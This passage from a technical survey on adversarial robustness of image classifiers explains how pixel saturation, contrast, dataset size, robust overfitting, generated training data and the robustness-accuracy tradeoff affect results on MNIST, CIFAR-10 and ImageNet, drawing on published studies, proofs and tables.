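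High saturation leaves photographs with no pixel values near the middle of the brightness range, as is naturally the case in MNIST. Of the 256 brightness steps in an image file, the two nearest the middle lie only 0.002 from 0.5. Saturation at level 8 moves them to 0.125 away from it, four times the attacker's budget. From level 8 onwards, no attack within the budget can push a value across 0.5, so a network that rounded each value to 0 or 1 would receive the same input whatever the attacker did. Ordinary networks reach 80.3% accuracy on images rounded this way. Rounding would therefore guarantee about 80% robust accuracy at level 8 and above, which is close to what adversarial training achieved, so a weak attack cannot be the whole reason for the rise in robust accuracy.

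The adversarially trained networks behave much as if they had learned to round each pixel value to black or white. Their standard accuracy stays near 80% from level 4 to the infinite level, while ordinary networks still reach about 93% at levels 8 and 16. The ordinary networks must be using the small differences that remain among the nearly black and nearly white values, which an attacker can alter freely. On fully binarized photographs, rounding would undo even perturbations as large as the MNIST budget of 0.3, so the tenfold difference between the two customary budgets would disappear. The remaining gap, between 80% accuracy on photographs and 98% on digits, reflects how much harder it is to recognise an object than a digit from two values per channel.

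Saturating photographs would not protect a real system in this way. In these experiments, the attacker changes the image after saturation. An attacker who could change the photograph before saturation could push pixel values near 0.5 to the other side, and saturation would enlarge those changes.

### Exposure and edges

The same sensitivity appears with gamma correction, a much more ordinary alteration that photographers use to adjust exposure. It replaces each pixel value x with x^γ, so a γ below 1 brightens an image and a γ above 1 darkens it. Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with γ between 0.6 and 1.4. Normally trained networks were almost equally accurate on all of them, but both the standard and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely.

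This is probably largely because the budget stays fixed while gamma correction changes the gaps between pixel values. The dark values 0.1 and 0.2 differ by 0.13 after correction with γ = 0.6 and by 0.065 with γ = 1.4. The budget of 8/255 is a quarter of the larger gap and almost half of the smaller one. Correction has the opposite effect on bright values, so the result depends on whether the useful detail lies in the light or the dark parts of the pictures. Ding and colleagues conclude that robustness measured on one set of photographs may overestimate or underestimate robustness on photographs of the same things taken with a different camera or in different light.

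Robustness is lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, but comparing the two datasets doesn't show whether this is because of the shades of grey or because some clothes are hard to tell apart. To help answer this, they ran an edge detector over the Fashion-MNIST images, which leaves only black-and-white outlines, and repeated the MNIST experiments on both the original images and the outlines.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
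|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edge-detected Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, and ordinary networks classify them less accurately. But robust accuracy is 21 points higher, and adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by about 1 point instead of 11. For these clothes, shading affects robustness more than the difficulty of the task does. However, edge detection also removes texture, and the attacker again perturbs the images after the transformation. Ding and colleagues advise anyone introducing a more difficult dataset for robustness research to ask whether it is "harder in the right way".

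### Two explanations that fall short

Saturation moves images towards the corners of the cube of possible images, which suggests two simple reasons for the gain in robustness. Ding and colleagues tested both.

One is that the attacker has less room. A value in the middle of the range can move by ε in both directions, while a value of exactly 0 or 1 can move in only one. The volume of the region open to the attacker around an image x is

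$$\mathrm{Vol}(x,\varepsilon) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \big( \min\{x_i+\varepsilon, 1\} - \max\{x_i-\varepsilon, 0\} \big).$$

The region of allowed perturbations is 2^d times smaller around an image at a corner than around one whose values all lie well inside the range. On average, full saturation shrinks this region for CIFAR-10 images by a factor of about 2^2,988. Ding and colleagues tested whether this matters by letting PGD leave the range from 0 to 1, which gives every image the same volume. If the smaller volume made saturated images more robust, the attack should have become much stronger on them. But robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original. The largest drop was on binarized MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. They attribute the small effect to adversarial examples lying in particular directions, while most of the extra volume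 lies elsewhere. The thresholding account gives a more specific reason, that pushing a black pixel below 0 never brings it closer to a cut-off.

The other explanation is that saturation moves the classes further apart. Xiong and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of separation. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is almost always close to 1, so Ding and colleagues used an average of Euclidean distances instead. They took each image's mean distance to the nearest tenth of the images from other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of these means within each class. This measure rose with robust accuracy across the altered datasets, with one small exception on MNIST.

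They then looked for datasets that have the same distance between classes but differ in robustness. Multiplying each pixel's distance from 0.5 by a factor below 1 brings the classes closer together, so a suitable factor can give the original or binarized MNIST the same distance between classes as a smoothed version.

| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, scaled | Binarized MNIST, scaled |
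|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The three datasets in each row have the same distance but robust accuracies up to 9 points apart, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Where the pixels lie relative to a cut-off predicts the order of the accuracies better. In the last row, binarized MNIST is scaled by a factor of 0.79, which moves black pixels to about 0.1 and white ones to about 0.9. Both are still 0.395 from 0.5, which is more than the budget of 0.3, so rounding would work as well as before. The smoothed digits have grey pixels around their strokes that an attacker can push across the cut-off.

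Cut-offs do not explain everything either. At saturation level 4, a perturbation can push only the middle two of the 256 pixel values to 0.5, and only barely. Yet the adversarially trained network reached 64.0% robust accuracy, about 16 points below its level at infinite saturation. Either those two values matter a great deal, or the network learns something like rounding from adversarial training only when the gap around 0.5 is wide.

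Ding and colleagues also asked whether larger networks or more images would remove the differences. A boundary that must keep its distance from both classes has less room, so a network whose boundary consists of flat pieces may need many more of them. Widening the network helped only up to a point. On the original CIFAR-10, networks of width 0.25, 1 and 4 had robust accuracies of 35.0%, 45.5% and 43.2%, and at level 8 they had 61.9%, 74.9% and 78.1%. The widest network resisted attacks on 90.3% of the original training images, so it had enough capacity to fit them, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images. With more training images, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions kept rising up to the full 50,000, while on MNIST it levelled off at 27,000.

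### Changing the task instead of the pixels

These experiments keep the task the same and change the pixels. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, did the reverse. They blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. Both groups were trained on the same kind of images, so a difference in robustness between them has to come from the task.

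They used ordinary training and attacked with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3. Since the tasks differ in difficulty, they measured how quickly accuracy falls relative to where it starts. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, their measure over the interval from ε₀ to ε₁ is

$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)} \int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon,$$

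which equals 1 if the attack has no effect and approaches 0 if accuracy collapses at once. They trained 20 networks of each of three designs per task, with matching starting weights. Networks trained to name the digit were more robust than those trained to name the object, in all three designs and at nearly every stage of training. Networks trained on the blends were mostly less robust than those trained on plain MNIST or plain CIFAR-10 for the same task. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that both the task and the image distribution matter.

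The digit result is the more convincing of the two, but it does not fully separate the task from the pixels. In a blend, a digit's strokes still stand out by half of the full range, while the cues to an object are fainter differences in colour and texture, so a network that classifies digits relies on a stronger signal. The comparison with the unblended datasets has a larger problem, because blending halves the contrast of both pictures while the budget stays the same. At ε = 0.25, an attacker could raise the background and lower the strokes until the digit vanished. FGSM is also a weak attack, so these results describe how fast undefended networks fail and may not apply to adversarially trained ones.

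### Contrast and the meaning of a fixed budget

In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) halved and doubled the contrast of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, trained a new network on each version, and attacked it at ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Standard accuracy on MNIST was almost the same at all three contrast levels, between 97.97% and 98.44%. Under attack, the low-contrast network trailed the others by 7 to 8 points at the smallest budget, and by 33 points under FGSM at the largest. Doubling the contrast raised accuracy by another 2 to 4 points at the smallest budget. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mostly followed the same pattern, though doubled contrast sometimes did worse than the original at 16/255.

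Most of this follows from arithmetic. Halving the contrast halves every pixel's distance from a fixed shade of grey, so a change of ε to the new image is equivalent to a change of 2ε to the old one, and the attacker effectively has twice the budget. Doubling the contrast effectively halves the budget until pixel values hit 0 or 1 and detail is lost, which may be why it sometimes reduced robustness. Pan and Zufelt suggest instead that higher contrast makes the important features easier to recognise. Separating this explanation from the change in effective budget would require scaling ε along with the contrast, which they did not do.

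On ImageNet, the attacks brought every undefended network below 5% accuracy, so no comparison was possible. With total variance minimization, a defence that smooths the image before the network classifies it, higher contrast gave higher accuracy under every attack. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy against the two strongest gradient attacks was lowest at the original contrast. Pan and Zufelt did not use adversarial training, so their study does not show whether the contrast effect also occurs with it. They also varied the image size, and the results followed a different pattern on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST.

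Scaling can also make an adversarially trained network less robust if it has never seen scaled images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) describes tests of networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues on slightly shifted and scaled test images, with a scaling factor of 0.7 for MNIST and 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST. The networks classified the transformed images as accurately as the originals, but small changes to the transformed images were enough to fool them. On MNIST, this is probably because the network had learned cut-offs suited to pixels at the ends of the range, and scaling brings those ends closer together. Ding and colleagues also trained on scaled digits, and robust accuracy on the original MNIST at a factor of 0.932 was 94.9%, almost the same as without scaling. The two results concern different scaling factors and attacks, but together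 they suggest that scaled digits are still easy to defend for a network trained on them.

### Attack strength and newer work

Ding and colleagues held the labels, network design, number of training images and training recipe constant within each dataset, which removes most of the confounds in a comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their transformations still change several properties at once. Saturation changes the share of extreme pixel values, the distances between images and the contrast of fine detail, and the same numerical perturbation budget is no longer equivalent across versions of a dataset.

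Their attacks were also mild by later standards, with 40 steps of PGD on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Longer or gradient-free attacks can find more errors on MNIST, as they did with the network of Mądry and colleagues, so the 3-point difference between binarized and original MNIST under PGD could shrink or grow under AutoAttack. The 12-point fall across the smoothed versions is harder to attribute to the attack. So is the rise on CIFAR-10, since rounding guarantees nearly the same figure at high saturation. Stronger attacks could change the shape of the curve most at the middle saturation levels, which have no such guarantee.

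No replication with current attacks and training recipes seems to have appeared by 2026. Newer studies that hold image content constant tend to vary something else. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), for example, shrinks high-resolution photographs to vary resolution while keeping the subject matter the same. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under attacks that do not use gradients, such as random noise, masks and changes of style. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average. The models differ in much more than their data, and these attacks are far weaker than PGD, so the result is only weak evidence about pixel statistics, though it suggests that the amount of data has a modest effect of its own.

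## How many training images robustness needs on each dataset

Robust accuracy levels off on MNIST before the full training set is used, but not on CIFAR-10. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, and that how many more depends on the data distribution. Their proofs use a Gaussian model and a Bernoulli model, whose two-valued coordinates resemble MNIST pixels.

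### The Gaussian model

Each input has d coordinates and belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Inputs of class +1 form a cloud around a centre θ*, and inputs of class −1 form an identical cloud around −θ*:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

Here y is the class, σ is the spread of the cloud in each coordinate, and c is a small constant. The coordinates of θ* are typically about 1 in size, while the noise can grow in proportion to d^{1/4}, which is about 7 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The class is therefore hard to tell from a single coordinate but almost certain from thousands of them together.

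One labelled example is enough to reach 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get weights w = yx, then classifies a new input by the sign of its weighted sum. The centre θ* contributes about d to the size of this sum. The noise in the training example is independent of the noise in the new input, so their products largely cancel and contribute only about σ²√d, which is at most c²d. If c is small enough, the centre outweighs the noise.

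An ℓ∞ attacker can move every coordinate in the harmful direction at once, which changes the sum by ε times the total absolute value of the weights. After one example the weights are mostly noise, and their total absolute value is of order d^{5/4}, so the attacker can shift the sum by about εd^{5/4}. This shift is more than d once ε exceeds roughly d^{−1/4}. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the shift drops below d when n exceeds about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times this many examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy for any ε up to 1/4.

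A cleverer method than averaging would not help much. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50% if

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

where c₂ is another constant. A classifier that gives every input the same label does equally well. The proof treats θ* as unknown and asks what the training examples reveal about it. Given those examples, new inputs of class +1 form a Gaussian cloud around some point z̄, and new inputs of class −1 form an identical cloud around −z̄. With few examples, z̄ lies close to the origin. If none of its coordinates is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z̄ from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both clouds then have their centre at the origin, and no classifier can tell them apart. The logarithm appears because the attacker must cover the largest of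 the d coordinates, which is somewhat larger than a typical one.

This attacker needs the training examples but not the classifier, and a single change per class works against every learning algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real adversarial examples also often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

At a fixed ε, an accurate classifier needs one example and a robust one needs on the order of √d, up to the logarithm. The value of √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. These values are better read as ratios of robust to standard sample size than as predicted numbers of images, because the theorems leave the constants open and the model was set up so that one example would be enough for standard accuracy. If nothing but the number of values per image changed, the ratio would about double from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and grow another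 sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

### The Bernoulli model

In the Bernoulli model, θ* and every input are patterns of +1s and −1s. Each coordinate of an input agrees with yθ* with probability 1/2 + τ, so a smaller τ makes the classes harder to tell apart. One training example is again enough for 99% standard accuracy, using the same weighted sum, if τ is at least of order d^{−1/4}. For 784 coordinates, as in MNIST, the proof works for any τ above about 0.23, so about 27% of the pixels can have the wrong sign.

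Linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the coordinates, do as badly here as in the Gaussian model. Even if the weights match θ* exactly, the sum on an unmodified input averages only 2τd, and an attacker with budget ε can reduce it by εd. Such a classifier therefore withstands a budget of τ but fails on almost every input at 3τ. At a budget of 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on. For budgets of order τ, linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples, again up to a logarithmic factor.

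Thresholding removes this penalty, for the same reason that rounding works on MNIST. If the classifier first replaces every coordinate with its sign, an attacker with ε below 1 has no effect, and the classifier learned from one example reaches 99% robust accuracy. The coordinates run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual pixel scale. The two models are about equally hard for standard accuracy, but the number of examples they need for robustness differs by a factor of about √d.

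### Experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues first compared training and test accuracy. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network reached about 90% robust accuracy on the test images, close to its figure on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network learned to resist attacks on practically all of the training images but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test images, where its standard accuracy was about 87%. The CIFAR-10 network was therefore large enough to be robust on its training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

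They then trained networks on nested random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN is useful for this because its additional images bring the total to more than 600,000. For each subset and test budget, they kept the best test accuracy across several training budgets and network sizes, to estimate the best accuracy possible with that much data. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. All attacks were PGD with 20 steps, so stronger attacks might lower the measured robust accuracy.

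The Bernoulli model suggests that a network with thresholding built in should need fewer images on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed filters,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x - (1-\varepsilon)),$$

where ε is the training budget. The network could have learned these filters by itself, as the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues did, so fixing them only reduced what it could express. Even so, it needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. With ordinary training and filters set for ε = 0.1, it came close to the best published robustness at a test budget of 0.1. Mądry and colleagues had less luck with hand-built thresholding features, which failed completely without adversarial training, but the customary MNIST budget is three times larger.

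The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This fits the theory, because CIFAR-10 photographs have no wide gap in their pixel values. The result is the paper's best evidence that the number of training images robustness needs depends on the data distribution.

### Whether the √d prediction holds for images

None of these experiments measures how the required number of images grows with d. That would require varying the number of pixels while keeping the task, the class separation and the relative budget fixed. Comparing the three datasets can't replace such an experiment, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same d, so the theory predicts the same √d factor for both, and MNIST has a different d but also differs from them in almost everything else. Nobody seems to have confirmed the √d rule on photographs.

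The prediction may not hold exactly. In the Gaussian model, every coordinate has independent noise, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so an image with four times as many pixels does not contain four times as much independent information. Schmidt and colleagues also note that the noise in real datasets may be much smaller than in their model, and that their lower bound applies only to algorithms that must work for most possible values of θ*. A network whose design already suits photographs could therefore need less data.

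A rough calculation also counts against a literal reading. If 27,000 images are enough on MNIST, as Ding and colleagues found, doubling the requirement gives 54,000 on CIFAR-10, only slightly more than its 50,000 training images. But experiments with millions of extra images show that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 keeps rising well beyond that point.

Newer theory has not filled this gap. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies when a network can fit its attacked training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Its experiments vary the number of training samples and the signal-to-noise ratio, on synthetic data with at most 22 training samples and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It reports how accuracy depends on those two quantities, but not how the number of training images needed for robustness grows with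 the number of pixels.

### Robust overfitting

Part of the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from training for too long. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or stays level even after the network fits every training image. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Robust accuracy then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

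| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
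| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet drops are the largest, though ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. However, Rice and colleagues used a different procedure for ImageNet, continuing to train networks that others had published, and in the ℓ∞ case robust accuracy varied a great deal over the last five passes through the data. The paper also gives two values for the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet, 76/255 in its table and 128/255 in its text. The comparison does not include MNIST, where Schmidt and colleagues had seen only a small gap between training and test images. Rice and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is a general property of adversarial training, but their evidence covers only photographs.

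The best ℓ∞ accuracies in the table rank in the same order as the average number of training images per class: about 7,300 on SVHN, 5,000 on CIFAR-10, 1,300 on ImageNet and 500 on CIFAR-100. Dividing these numbers by √d would put ImageNet below CIFAR-100, but the best accuracy is higher on ImageNet. This comparison doesn't support the √d rule, though it is weak evidence because it covers only four datasets, with two budgets and tasks of unequal difficulty.

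Early stopping is a simple remedy, and the stopping point can be chosen without the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopped training a smaller network when its robust accuracy on them peaked. The network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% at the best point for the test set. With early stopping, plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also matched TRADES, a later method that balances standard against robust error. Researchers had regarded TRADES as a substantial improvement, but its published result had also relied on early stopping.

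Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but still overfitted. Using more data did better than early stopping, but the other usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, masking out part of each image (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup), did not.

### Extra images and generated images

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large public collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary classifier can label them because, as Schmidt and colleagues found, standard accuracy requires far fewer images than robust accuracy. The smaller network's best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Robust accuracy fluctuated so much late in training that it averaged only 52.9% over the last five passes, so this gain, too, depended on stopping training at the right moment.

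Later work replaces collected images with generated ones. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, can learn from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and then produce any number of new ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with the number and quality of such images. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) ranging from 35.5 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. A lower FID means that the generated images resemble real ones more closely.

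One of their fitted formulas for the test loss under attack is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta},$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. The third term is a floor that remains however large N and D become, and it is higher when the generated images are worse. The formula also predicted the loss accurately for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when they fitted it.

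The fits imply that image quality determines how much additional images help. With good generators, extra computation was best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, but with the worst generator, most of it had to go into a larger network because adding more poor images helped little.

Guided by these formulas, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million samples that reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% standard accuracy. The previous best on the RobustBench leaderboard was about 71%, and Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network had 53.42% under the same attacks. Not all of the 20-point gain over the early-stopped network comes from the data, since the newer network is also larger and uses a different loss. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, more than the previous record, which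 used both generated images and real photographs.

This success may come from the generator's built-in assumptions about what photographs look like, since it learned only from the original training set, or a similar one, and has no more information about CIFAR-10 than that set contains. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that prior information of this kind could get around their lower bound.

### The predicted plateau and the human test

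The formulas predict that even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. They also predict that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the best network needed. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, from networks that had reached at most 74%, and a better training method could change the curve.

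Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people would also fail on some of the attacked images. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images, then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody tested, they would have averaged 90.46% on the whole test set. On the same assumption, GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that labelled the same images, would have reached 85.31%.

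They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The human figure is close to the predicted plateau, but this may be partly a coincidence. The study had few participants, they knew its purpose, and the attacks targeted a network rather than them. CIFAR-10 photographs are also so small that the participants made mistakes on the originals too. The evidence is stronger that some changes within the budget alter what people see, since Jacobsen and colleagues found the same on MNIST at ε = 0.3. If this is true for a sizeable share of CIFAR-10 images, more training data cannot close the whole gap to 100%.

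This limit does not appear in the Gaussian model, where enough data brings robust accuracy to 99% as long as ε is small compared with the distance between the classes. The model describes the effect of having too few examples, but the plateau occurs because ε is too large for some images. The next section covers a different theoretical limit, in which robustness lowers standard accuracy even with unlimited data.

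### Scaling up on ImageNet

Researchers have also used more training images on ImageNet, both real and generated. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) increased the training set from about 1 million images to more than 1 billion, collected from the web. To limit computation, the training starts with a long phase of weak attacks and ends with a short phase of strong ones. A network with a billion weights reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented in 2025, raised this to 71.54% with generated images and larger networks.

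These figures are close to the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, but the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half as large, so they do not show that the two datasets are equally hard. The networks also grew along with their training sets, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise from Rice and colleagues' 37.3% is due to data. The 2025 paper still reports overfitting on attacked images, caused by an oscillating training loss, and describes earlier gains from generated images on ImageNet as limited.

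Diffusion models may have a better use than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the internal features that a diffusion model computes from an image as an extra training signal for the classifier. On ImageNet, adding this signal to training with generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% and its standard accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30%. On CIFAR-10, the paper varied the number of generated images from none to 50 million and found that adding more was still important.

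Without adversarial training, the amount of data seems to matter much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compared the 36 vision models discussed in the previous section, found that ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors, by 3.2 points. But models with more training data also tended to be larger. When the study fitted data and model size together, ten times as many weights lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while ten times as much data lowered it by only 0.46, or about 2 points over the study's whole range of training-set sizes.

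The quality of the images also seemed to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than the rates for models trained on about 155 times as many web images. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work, so their estimates may not apply to robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

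## The accuracy cost of adversarial training on each dataset

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, by an amount that depends on the dataset. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on MNIST and about 8 points on CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, enough data would eliminate this drop, because one classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution in which no classifier can be both, however many examples it is trained on.

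### A distribution in which robustness must cost accuracy

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The first feature is strong because it agrees with the label 95% of the time when p = 0.95. Each of the other d features is weak because its average value is η for one class and −η for the other, while its noise has a standard deviation of 1. If d is 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, and η is 3/√d, then η is about 0.054, and a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label.

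Averaging all d weak features reduces the noise to 1/√d, a third of η, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. The classifier with the highest standard accuracy therefore relies mainly on the weak features, and the strong feature improves its accuracy only slightly.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. Their mean moves from ηy to −ηy, so they have the same distribution as the weak features of the other class, and the averaging classifier falls below 1% accuracy. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which would take a change of at least 1. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, its standard and robust accuracy are both 95%.

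Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a standard error of at most δ, its robust accuracy at any ε of 2η or more satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof compares the classifier's accuracy on unmodified and attacked inputs. On unmodified inputs, the weak features always come from the true class, so they conflict with the strong feature only when it is wrong, with probability 1 − p. Let a be the share of these conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong feature, and b the share of the remaining cases in which it predicts the opposite of both. The standard error is then (1 − p)a + pb. After the attack, the weak features always come from the wrong class, so they conflict with the strong feature when it is right, with probability p. The classifier is now right when it follows the strong feature in a conflict or predicts the opposite of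 both when they agree, so its robust accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b. Since p is larger than 1 − p, the most robust classifier with standard error δ makes all its errors on unmodified inputs in conflicts. This means a = δ/(1 − p) and b = 0, which gives the bound pδ/(1 − p) on robust accuracy.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with a standard error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a standard error of 4% has at most 76%. At 5% the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it. Full robustness therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points in this model, the error rate of the strong feature.

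If real datasets work similarly, the drop in accuracy from adversarial training should depend on how much of a network's accuracy comes from details that the attacker can change. This fits Ding and colleagues' results on altered datasets, where the drop almost disappeared on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and shrank from 11 points to 1 on edge-detected Fashion-MNIST.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this model, a support vector machine (a standard kind of linear classifier) trained to minimise the ordinary loss reaches over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack instead gives it an accuracy of p on both measures. Here adversarial training reduces standard accuracy only as much as robustness requires, so a better algorithm could not avoid the drop.

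### Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet

To see whether real data has strong and weak features, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the MNIST digits 5 and 7 apart. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. Standard test accuracy was 92.10% for the ordinary classifier and 70.05% for the adversarially trained one. They list the latter's robust accuracy as 74.65%, which cannot be right because robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy, so the weights are better evidence here than the accuracies.

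They also trained convolutional networks on the full datasets at several budgets. The table gives the results for PGD attacks. Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 99.3% on MNIST and 92.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Change from ordinary training (points) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 99.4% | +0.1 | 95.1% |
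| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 99.0% | −0.3 | 92.9% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 97.4% | −1.9 | 89.9% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 99.2% | −0.1 | 88.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 2.5 | 97.8% | −1.5 | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.6% | −2.6 | 69.9% |
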